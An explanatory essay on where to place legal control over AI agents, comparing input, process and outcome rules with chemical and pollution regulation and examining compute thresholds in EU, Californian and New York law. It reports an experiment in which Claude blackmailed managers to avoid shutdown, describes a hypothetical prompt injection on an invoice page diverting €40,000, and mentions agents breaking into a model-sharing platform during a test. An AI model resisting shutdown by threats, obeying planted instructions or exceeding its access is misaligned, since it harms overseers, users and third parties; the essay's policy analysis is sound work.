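# Where to place the point of control when regulating autonomous AI agents: inputs, process or outcomes

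## AI agents and the places where a rule can take hold

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through tools, accounts or other software. Companies use agents to write software, run business tasks and handle customer requests, and governments are working out how to regulate them. The point of control is where a rule applies in the chain from building a system to the harm it may do. A law can limit the computing power or data used to build a system, restrict what the finished system may access, require companies to manage the risks, or attach a standard or a penalty to the results. Regulators of chemical plants, food factories and banks have long faced the same choice.

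### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent usually has the same kind of language model at its core. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), the model becomes an agent when it has access to tools, meaning other software it can operate, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. The model takes in the result of each tool use and picks the next step, and this loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

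*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise test to decide which commercial products to count. A system qualified if it could work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle instructions that leave out details. Thirty products met these criteria and further ones for prominence and availability. Each of these abilities existed in some form before. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the combination of persistence, autonomy, goals and an open environment in one general-purpose system is new.

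Agents matter legally because they shorten the path to harm. When a chatbot writes malicious code, somebody still has to run it, but an agent can run the code itself.

The term "AI agent" has no settled legal definition. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the European Union's AI Act does not define the term, but that its definitions of an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model" are broad enough to cover agents. The lack of a definition therefore matters less than one might expect, at least for whether the Act applies.

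### Who sets the goal and who picks the means

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) bases its legal analysis on a distinction, taken from Miehling and colleagues, between two kinds of autonomy. Goal autonomy is the power to decide what to aim for, and on the paper's account only the human user has it. Solution autonomy is the power to decide how to get there, which the user grants to the agent. Miehling and colleagues set fairly demanding conditions for solution autonomy. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat acts towards a set temperature but fails the last two conditions.

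Solution autonomy, in which humans set the goal and the agent chooses the means, is enough to cause serious trouble. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent found emails showing that managers planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not pursue the goal while offline, and without being told to use blackmail, it threatened to disclose personal information unless the managers cancelled the shutdown.

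This is awkward for regulation because, as Reed and colleagues put it, the law has so far assumed that whoever is responsible for an activity also controls how it is carried out. Employers are already responsible for staff who act unexpectedly, but Reed and colleagues think agents are only partly comparable to staff, because an agent's decisions do not follow human patterns of thought and its explanation of them may have no connection with what produced them.

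*Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) instead defines agentic systems as capable of formulating goals themselves. The two views are probably closer than they look. An agent told to "make money" (an example Staufer and colleagues use) has to set itself dozens of smaller goals, and the vaguer the instruction, the less it means to say that the user "kept" the goal. Even then, an identifiable person or company gave the instruction, and a lawyer can use that fact.

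### Four steps of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out its steps without a person approving them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Autonomy is also separate from how many tools the agent can use. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while another with dozens of tools may ask before using each one.

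Engineers have long graded automation, and the history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea remote operation. Feng and colleagues define five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "consultant" in this scale is the user, but in the scale of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside Feng's, it is the AI.

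For placing a legal rule, the useful question is when a person gets to see an action, and four steps cover it:

1. A person approves each action. This is close to Feng's "operator" level, and to the lowest of the four levels in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where the system can start nothing further without confirmation.
2. A person approves only risky actions, such as logins and payments. Feng and colleagues call this person the approver.
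3. A person reviews afterwards. Feng's "observer" can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot steer.
4. The agent runs continuously and delegates to other agents. Feng's scale ends with the observer. The additions here come from Reed and colleagues, who count recruiting other AIs among the defining features of agents, and from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which in *The Mills Review* (2026) expects retail finance to become "continuous and delegated".

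Feng's collaborator and consultant levels are mostly about who plans the work, so they do not map neatly onto any one step.

Existing products already cover this range. Staufer and colleagues found four that ask for approval only at high-risk moments, such as logins and payments. They also found six business products that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs. A single product can also cover several steps of the range. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but its agents can also run in the background without it.

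The first step gives less protection than its description suggests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before each action by default, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may do somewhat better. Even so, a law that requires human approval could easily result in people approving actions without assessing them.

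People also move along the scale on their own. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving actions beforehand to interrupting the agent as it works.

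### A purchasing agent, from training to a harmful payment

A hypothetical furniture maker wants an agent to buy its packaging and instructs it to keep the warehouse stocked with cardboard boxes at the lowest price. The agent reads supplier data, negotiates by email and pays.

The chain begins with the developer, the company that trains the underlying model. Training requires data, chips and a large number of arithmetic operations, which are counted in FLOP and called the training compute. An input rule applies at this stage, before anyone knows what tasks an agent will use the model for. It restricts what goes into building a model, for example by capping compute or banning certain training data.

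The furniture maker later becomes a deployer, the company that puts an agent built on the model to use. (A software firm often stands between the model's developer and the deployer, which makes it harder to decide whom a rule should bind.) The furniture maker connects the agent to its supplier database, email and bank account. At this point an access rule can limit what the running agent may reach, such as data, credentials, tools or money. It is in effect an input rule applied during use. The rule might let the agent pay only accounts that staff have registered, or cap each payment at €2,000. Singapore's digital ministry recommends limits of this general kind, along with human approval at significant checkpoints, in the guidance it announced in January 2026 under the title *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

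A process rule, which scholars call management-based regulation, applies to the company around the agent and requires it to identify, control and record its own risks. The furniture maker would have to notice that someone might trick the agent into paying the wrong party, decide what to do about that, test the safeguard, watch for failures and correct them. It might well arrive at the same €2,000 cap, but the firm, which knows its own suppliers, would pick the number, and the regulator would check whether it had followed the process. A process rule can also bind the developer, long before the agent exists, so it isn't tied to a single point in the chain.

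The agent writes to three suppliers, negotiates an 8% discount from one, and the boxes arrive. But on the web page where the supplier posts its invoices, a thief has planted a line of text directing any software that reads it to use a new bank account. The agent treats the line as an instruction and sends €40,000 to the thief. The supplier, a small firm, has delivered the goods but hasn't been paid. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to it in two of the five browser agents they studied.

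An outcome rule applies at this end of the chain, to the agent's results. It can set a measured standard that the agent must meet, such as no more than one misdirected payment in 100,000 during testing, or it can impose a penalty or damages after harm has occurred.

How much a person could have done about the €40,000 payment depends on the step of autonomy. At step two, somebody sees the payment before it goes out but may not check the account number. At step three, a reviewer finds it in the log the next morning. At step four, the purchasing agent may have passed the job to a separate payment agent, and the log of the payment may belong to another company.

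Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, where it chose stock, set prices and found suppliers. Claude found products that people wanted but lost money over the month because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

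### Trigger, duty and sanction

Arguments about "what the law should target" tend to confuse three questions, which can have different answers. The first is what brings a company under the rule (the trigger), which is usually some measured quantity. The second is what the company must do once the rule applies (the duty), and the third is what it gets punished for (the sanction).

Suppose a law covers every agent built on a model above a certain training compute, requires the deployer to keep a fraud-control plan, and imposes a fine only when a payment harms somebody. The trigger is an input, the duty is a process and the sanction depends on an outcome. Compute serves as a measurable proxy for a risk that no one can measure directly. The objection that compute is a weak indicator of payment fraud is a fair one against the trigger, but it does not apply to the plan or the fine. The law also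 does not limit compute, since a developer may use as much as it likes.

The EU's AI Act mixes targets in much this way. One set of its rules applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The trigger is mainly how capable the model is, and the Commission notes that its autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The duty that follows is risk management. Another set applies to "high-risk" systems, and there, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the trigger is largely the use the provider intends, with eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. The duties combine continuous risk management with appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, so process and outcome sit side by side. (EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.)

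A product sold only for buying boxes would presumably fall outside the eight areas. If the furniture maker used a general-purpose agent to buy the same boxes from the same bank account, the classification could depend on the provider's documentation. Under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all its materials, and a disclaimer alone is not enough.

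Reed and colleagues interpret most of the Act's duties on companies that use high-risk systems as duties of care. On their reading, a company must ensure that monitoring exists, so a missing log is a breach even if nothing went wrong. A bad result is not in itself a breach, because the company does not guarantee that harm will be avoided.

EU data protection law applies when personal data is processed, and it imposes duties about outcomes that are, on their face, absolute. When an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected the argument. Yet the severity of the sanction depends a good deal on process. Reed and colleagues also find that regulators go easier on organisations that followed official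 guidance or had good governance in place, which in practice lowers an absolute duty to something like due diligence.

The same quantity can trigger a duty or define it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose scoring an agent's degree of agency from the model's internal activity, based on how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They acknowledge that the measurement still needs validation. A regulator could use the score to decide how an agent must be tested before release, or set a ceiling that no agent may exceed. Feng and colleagues suggest a certificate, which would be easier to check. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. For the furniture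 maker, a ceiling at step two would work as an access rule, since the agent could not reach the €40,000 until a person had signed.

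## How regulators choose what to regulate

A government that wants to keep AI purchasing agents from paying thieves could require a specific safeguard, such as a cap on each payment. It could also set a maximum error rate, or require companies to write and follow a fraud-prevention plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when each kind of rule makes sense. Coglianese and Lazer were writing about industries such as meat processing and chemicals, but their argument depends mainly on what a government can find out and how much that costs, so most of it also applies to AI agents.

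### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output stages. Outputs include side effects on other people, such as pollution and injuries. Process rules apply at the planning stage. Rules at the acting stage prescribe equipment or steps, such as a certain type of valve, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation. Performance-based rules apply at the output stage, where they set the result and leave the method to the firm.

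If research, rule-writing and inspection cost nothing, a government could reach the same result at any of the three stages. In practice they are expensive, and the framework focuses on two conditions that affect the expense. One is how cheaply the government can measure outputs, or something closely correlated with them. The other is how homogeneous the sector is. A sector counts as homogeneous only if most of its firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable.

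Where firms are alike and outputs are cheap to measure, technology and performance rules can both work, but a performance rule will usually cost less because firms can look for the cheapest method. *Evaluating Instruments of Environmental Policy* (Keohane, 2000) gives an example of the waste a technology rule can cause. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act in effect made power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas, regardless of how much the plants emitted.

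Prescribing the method makes more sense where firms are alike but outputs are hard to measure. Driesen and Sinden's *The Missing Instrument* (2009) mentions a US rule that required demolition crews to wet buildings down to keep asbestos out of the air. Measuring the fibres that drift off a site would be difficult, but an inspector can see whether the walls are wet.

Performance rules suit industries where firms differ and outputs are cheap to measure. Power plants, for example, differ in age, boiler and fuel, but a monitor in the smokestack can record the sulphur dioxide from any of them. To meet the same limit, one plant can buy cleaner coal and another can install a scrubber.

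In the remaining situation, firms differ and outputs are hard to measure. Meat plants, for example, use varied, fast-changing processes, and an inspector cannot detect bacteria by looking at a carcass and smelling it. The government can't name one method that suits every firm or easily check the result, which leaves process rules. A firm knows its own plant better than any official does, but it has little reason to spend money on other people's safety or to reveal what it knows. A process rule is meant to make the firm use that knowledge for the public.

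Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of management-based regulation "just potential", because a firm can write a plan that mostly protects its own budget. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash found improvements under such strategies but thought them too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment.

AI agents are clearly a varied and fast-changing technology. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Coglianese, 2023) stresses that machine-learning algorithms differ widely in type and use and keep evolving. How well regulators can measure the harm agents cause is less clear, because it depends on the harm. A misdirected payment shows up on a bank statement, while a leak of confidential data may never be discovered. The framework therefore supports performance rules for harms that are easy to measure and process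 rules for those that are not, possibly at the same company.

### When a plan is enough

A process rule can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer work out which is necessary with a model in two stages. First the firm decides whether to plan, at a cost Cp. Only after planning does it learn M, its net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. The government can attach a penalty P1 to not planning, and a penalty P2 to planning and then doing nothing. Both are expected values, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors notice. The firm's options pay as follows:

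- no plan: −P1
- a plan that stays on paper: −Cp − P2
- a plan that the firm carries out: M − Cp

A firm that already has a plan will carry it out if M is greater than −P2. It will make a plan if E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1, where E(M) is the payoff it expects from the second stage. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a saving of $1 million and otherwise reveals nothing worth doing. E(M) is then $100,000, so the firm will plan even without a law if planning costs less than that.

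When planning is worth its cost and the plan is profitable, the government needs no mandate. The European Union's voluntary environmental management scheme, EMAS, is based on the assumption that both conditions hold, since pollution is often a sign of waste.

In scenario B, planning costs more than the firm expects to gain from it, say $150,000 against $100,000, but it would reveal a profitable change. An expected penalty of just over $50,000 for not planning is enough to make the firm plan. Once the firm has paid for the planning and found the saving, it carries out the plan in its own interest. Massachusetts relies on this in its law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out.

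In Scenario C, the reverse, the firm plans willingly but then finds that the measure that would help the public would cost it money. The government now has to enforce implementation, which can discourage the firm from planning in the first place. If the figures above also include a 10% chance that the study uncovers a $2 million safety measure that is useful only to the public and that the regulator will insist on, E(M) falls from plus $100,000 to minus $100,000, and the firm does better not to do the study. If it does the study anyway, it has a reason to hide what it found. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement needs at least some planning requirements beside it, so that the regulator can see what the firm learned.

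In scenario D the firm has no incentive to plan or to follow through, so the government has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. Their example is food, where investigators struggle to trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant often escapes the cost. This case is also the hardest to police, because firms will write poor plans if the regulator cannot judge them and ignore good plans if it cannot check implementation. To make a firm spend $2 million, the expected penalty, P2, must also exceed $2 million. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected value of only $1 million.

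The furniture maker in the earlier example could be in two scenarios at once. If its agent pays a thief, the firm still owes the supplier €40,000, so a duty to examine the risk might be enough (scenario B). If the agent leaks the supplier's bank details, most of the loss falls on the supplier, so the firm may need regulatory pressure at both stages (scenario D).

### Means or ends, narrow or broad

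The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, examined the same problem for pipelines and offshore drilling in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Their committee found that officials used the terms "prescriptive" and "performance-based" too loosely for useful comparison. It instead classified rules by whether they require a means (do this) or an end (achieve or avoid this), and by whether they target one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

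| Type | Example | Closest term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow means | Install a particular type of valve | Technology-based rule |
| Narrow ends | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | Outcome rule: measured standard |
| Broad means | Run a safety management programme | Process rule |
| Broad ends | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards | Outcome rule: penalty for harm |

American car regulation uses both narrow and broad rules. For crash safety, the federal road safety agency issues hundreds of narrow standards on lights, brakes and other parts. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and, as the National Academies point out, lets the company decide on weight and engine size.

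Under this classification, process rules regulate means. A firm that runs a proper safety programme has complied even if its plant has an accident. People often mistakenly call these rules performance-based because they leave firms so much freedom.

A regulator still cannot tell from the table which type to choose. The National Academies' committee considered most claims about the merits of each type anecdotal, and found little systematic research on which type works where. The regulators it studied generally combined several types.

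### Where inputs fit

Neither scheme has a separate category for input rules. Coglianese and Lazer deal with inputs in a footnote about measuring outputs. They point out that a government does not need carbon dioxide detectors because it can calculate emissions from the fuel. They therefore treat measuring the input as one way of measuring the output. In the National Academies' table, a limit on fuel would presumably count as a narrow means, like the valves.

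Within this framework, anyone who defends an input rule has to show that the input is closely correlated with the harm. The carbon in a fuel is chemically related to the carbon dioxide released by burning it, but Keohane notes that the correlation with emissions would weaken if devices that capture the gas after burning became common. He would still regulate the fuel, because monitoring every car owner would cost far too much. No comparable law connects training compute with misdirected payments, so anyone defending a compute rule would need evidence of how closely the two are correlated.

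Driesen and Sinden argue that inputs matter as more than a proxy for harm. Burning less petrol reduces smog, carcinogens, carbon dioxide and oily runoff, as well as pollution from drilling, shipping and refining, while an exhaust filter removes only some of the fumes. On this view, an input limit can be worthwhile even if the input is a poor predictor of any single harm, because the limit reduces many harms together. But the limit has to be broad. They acknowledge that restricting only high-sulphur coal leads to more mining of low-sulphur coal. A broad limit also removes some of the input's benefits.

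For AI, the two arguments support different laws. Driesen and Sinden's reasoning could support a cap on training compute, since a cap would limit every use of the largest models at once. A law that uses compute only as a trigger does not cap compute, so it has to rely on compute as a proxy.

### Before, during and after building an algorithm

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, divide rules by when they apply. A rule can apply before training, for example by banning the use of applicants' race in a credit model. It can apply between training and deployment, when the regulator can test the finished model on a simulated recession. It can also apply after deployment, to the loans the model approved. The regulator also chooses when to check compliance, though it cannot check a rule about the finished model before that model exists. It can check a ban on certain data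 before it grants a licence, before release, or only after somebody complains.

These periods do not match Coglianese and Lazer's stages. For example, the furniture maker plans its fraud controls long after another company trained the model. Gillis and colleagues' evaluation obligations, their nearest equivalent to process rules, can apply in any of the three periods.

Their main argument applies to the period between training and deployment. In their example, a lender chooses between a risky and a cautious credit model. In good times, the risky model is worth 6 to the lender and 5 to the regulator, who wants more people to get credit. In bad times, it is worth 2 to the lender and −1 to the regulator. The cautious model is worth 4 to the lender in good times and 1 in bad times, and 2 to the regulator in both. Three times in four, the training data point to good times, which then follow with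 a probability of two-thirds. Otherwise, the data show that bad times are certain.

Without regulation, the lender always picks the risky model, which is worth 2 to the regulator on average. If the regulator punishes every bad result severely, cutting the lender's payoff to −6, the lender always picks the cautious model, even when the data favour the risky one and both sides would prefer it. The regulator's average payoff stays at 2, while the lender's falls from 4 to 2.5. If the regulator instead checks before release whether the choice fitted the data, the regulator's average payoff rises to 2.75, minus the cost of checking. It can save three-quarters of that cost by checking only after risky loans go bad.

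The result in this example depends heavily on the severity of the penalty. A milder penalty that cuts the payoff to zero would lead the lender to the right choice in both cases, without any inspection of the model. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the milder penalty could fail if the warning of bad times were less certain. An outcome rule depends more on getting the penalty right than a check on the model does.

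Algorithms give regulators a new opportunity to inspect a decision procedure before it is used, since human loan officers have no finished procedure to inspect. But a regulator may understand a complex model only through simplified summaries or a few test cases, and developers who test on a small scale as they build can blur the line between development and deployment.

### Four tests for a target

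None of these works sets out the four tests below. They are a synthesis, made here for comparing rules on AI agents.

1. Can the regulator measure the target? If it cannot, it has to use a proxy. For factories this may be the most they could possibly emit, and Montero (2005) warns in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions* that trading permits on that basis can leave actual pollution higher or lower than conventional regulation would.
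2. Does the target track harm? Keohane weighs this correlation against the cost of measurement. It has to hold at each firm and keep holding as technology changes, so Coglianese and Lazer's question about how alike firms are comes in here.
3. Can the regulated party control it? Gillis and colleagues' lender chooses its model but has no influence over a recession, and a rule that punishes bad luck can make firms too cautious.
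4. Does the signal come in time? *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* accepts that regulators know more after the event, but argues that waiting can have prohibitive social costs, especially when the firm responsible has limited liability.

A coal-burning factory with one chimney, upwind of a town, illustrates the tests. Keohane describes a chain of possible targets, from technology and inputs through emissions and air quality to damage. To these, the table adds the factory's own pollution plan.

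| Target | Measurable? | Tracks harm? | Under the factory's control? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution plan | Easy to see, hard to judge | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Scrubber | Yes | Only if it runs properly | Yes | Yes |
| Sulphur in the coal | Yes | Yes, unless a scrubber removes it | Yes | Yes |
| Sulphur dioxide from the chimney | Yes, with a monitor | Fairly well; wind matters | Yes | Yes |
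| Sulphur dioxide in the town's air | Yes | Better | Partly; other sources add to it | Usually |
| Illness in the town | Yes, but hard to link to one chimney | It is the harm | Partly | No |

Chimney emissions are the best overall target. A target closer to the harm correlates more strongly with it, but the factory has less control over that target, and illness appears only when it is too late to prevent. If the town's smoke came from ten thousand household chimneys, monitors would be too expensive and the sulphur in the coal would be the better target.

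The order changes again if the worry is an explosion in the factory's boiler. Explosions are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and the National Academies note that a change in the risk of such rare events seldom shows up in incident data. Records of near misses may help, but the committee doubted that they track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable limit. The chimney monitor doesn't help either. The best target may be a plan for finding and controlling the hazards, which was one of the weaker targets for smoke, together with some narrow rules on valves and inspections.

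## Limits on compute, data and other inputs to building a model

In the factory example, the sulphur in the coal was a workable target because the sulphur in the smoke depends on it chemically. Chemical safety law relies on a similar link between the quantity of a substance and the damage it can do. Legislators have applied this method to AI by counting the arithmetic operations used to build a model, although the link between operations and harm is less firm.

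### Chlorine by the pound, peroxide by the percentage

In the United States, a site that keeps more than 2,500 pounds (about 1,130 kg) of chlorine in one process must run a risk management programme under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers at the site, sets its threshold at 1,500 pounds. Suppliers commonly ship chlorine in 2,000-pound containers, so a company with one full container is over OSHA's threshold but under the EPA's, and a second container puts it over both. A third law, on emergency planning, requires a site to tell local officials about its chlorine from 100 pounds upwards. This is the lightest of the three duties, so it seems sensible that it has the lowest threshold.

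All of these figures are thresholds that trigger duties. A company may hold as much chlorine as it likes if it carries out the required safety duties. The EPA sets a separate threshold for each of 77 toxic substances, between 500 and 20,000 pounds, depending on how poisonous the substance is and how readily it gets into the air.

The European Union's regulation on explosives precursors (2019/1148) limits the concentration at which private individuals may buy ordinary chemicals that have been used to make bombs. Weaker solutions are allowed because they have household uses and are much harder to misuse. Individuals may not buy hydrogen peroxide above 12% by weight, unless a member state licenses them to buy it at up to 35%. The limit also depends on who is buying. Businesses may buy stronger solutions for their trade, but the seller must check that the trade is real and report suspicious transactions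 within 24 hours.

Some firms have responded to threshold quantities by switching to safer substitutes, and others by cutting their stocks. Paul Orum's survey for the Center for American Progress, *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), identified 284 American facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes or moved to safer places. Many were water utilities that had replaced chlorine gas with bleach or ultraviolet light. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran an anti-terrorism programme with its own threshold quantities until 2023, reported that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or otherwise changed their holdings. Neither figure isolates the effect of the threshold. Orum was looking for successes, and the attacks of September 2001 gave utilities a separate reason to get rid of chlorine.

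A firm cannot easily stay under the threshold by splitting its chemical stock, because the EPA counts connected tanks as one process, and also separate tanks that are close enough for one accident to involve both. A firm that keeps its tanks far apart avoids the rule but partly achieves its purpose, since it reduces the largest cloud that one accident can release. Holding less and ordering more often, however, moves some of the danger onto the roads. There is little evidence on how many firms did that.

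The link between a chemical's quantity and its hazard is physical. In the EPA's worst-case planning, a 90-ton rail car of chlorine endangers people up to about 14 miles away, and a smaller tank endangers people over a shorter distance. The link is also stable, because a pound of chlorine is as poisonous today as when the EPA wrote its list. The method fails when the list omits a dangerous substance. The fertiliser depot that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, killing 15 people, had registered with the EPA because it stored ammonia, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list.

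### The compute lines in current law

Three laws now use training compute as a trigger for duties on risk management and disclosure.

| Law | Line | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer can contest the classification; the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
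| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

In Europe, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. New York's legislature first passed a bill that also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's answers, but the governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

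None of these laws caps compute, so the lines have to earn their place as proxies.

### Counting to 10²⁵

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

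A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 10% under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens the figure is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the model is over. A developer that stays at 15 trillion tokens but then spends another 11% or so on reinforcement learning also reaches the line. (Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and N then means the active ones. A regulator who knew only the total size would overestimate the compute.)

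Models do not change abruptly between 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, just as the danger from chlorine does not change abruptly between 2,499 and 2,501 pounds. Any numerical threshold has this defect. The more serious problem is that the significance of a given amount of compute changes over time.

### A fixed line weakens as training improves

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a certain ability needs C₀ today, then after t months it needs

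C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

More recently, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from many tests into one scale of capability and compared it with the compute used to build each model. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls around sixfold each year, halving every 4.6 months. The figures below apply both rates to a capability that initially needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

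| Time elapsed | Halving every 8 months | Six times less each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years at the faster rate, a developer could match the model the legislators had in mind with less than half a percent of the original compute, and the threshold would not apply to the new model.

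Some estimates are far higher. The LessWrong forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one in its title. A reader objected that the result depends on including a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look like a huge improvement. The reader accepted that the effect is real, and suggested separate figures for progress among the most efficient developers and for the speed at which others catch up with an expensive model. The second figure may matter more for a legal threshold, because an inefficient developer can be the first to reach a dangerous ability, and efficient developers can then reach it with compute far below the threshold.

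In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss strong models, and said that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, which the evaluation group METR investigated, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most companies'.

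Others want to raise the European threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the compute in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. The two camps disagree more about the threshold's purpose than about the facts. A single number can't serve both purposes for long, because it would have to rise with the largest training runs to cover only the few models at the frontier, and fall as methods improve to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

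### Why regulators still reach for compute

Ansari gives three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity; it is excludable, because governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips; and it can be counted. Few firms can afford a large run, and a developer also has to plan the compute before training starts, so a regulator can know about the run months before anyone can test the result. Compute therefore does better than almost anything else on the fourth test set out earlier, whether the signal comes in time.

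Training compute does much worse as a proxy for harm, especially for agents. A model can use more compute while it works, by reasoning at length or trying several approaches. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning for one task, or one part in 45 million of its training compute. This extra compute may determine whether the agent succeeds, but it doesn't count towards any of the three thresholds.

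Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, transfers ability without most of the computing used to train the larger model. A law can partly deal with this by counting the computing used to produce the training data, as the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do for synthetic data. New York's abandoned clause instead named distilled models directly.

Fine-tuning is harder to cover. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training on 300 million tokens of specialised text takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the original run, and can be enough to change what the model will do. Lowering the fraction to catch such changes would cover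 practically everyone who adapts a model for a business.

EU, American and British policy has relied on compute figures that companies report themselves. Ansari finds that none of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed all its training runs. In the Anthropic disclosure, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If well-informed observers can misjudge the compute of a company with no obvious reason to mislead them, a regulator would struggle to spot a false report.

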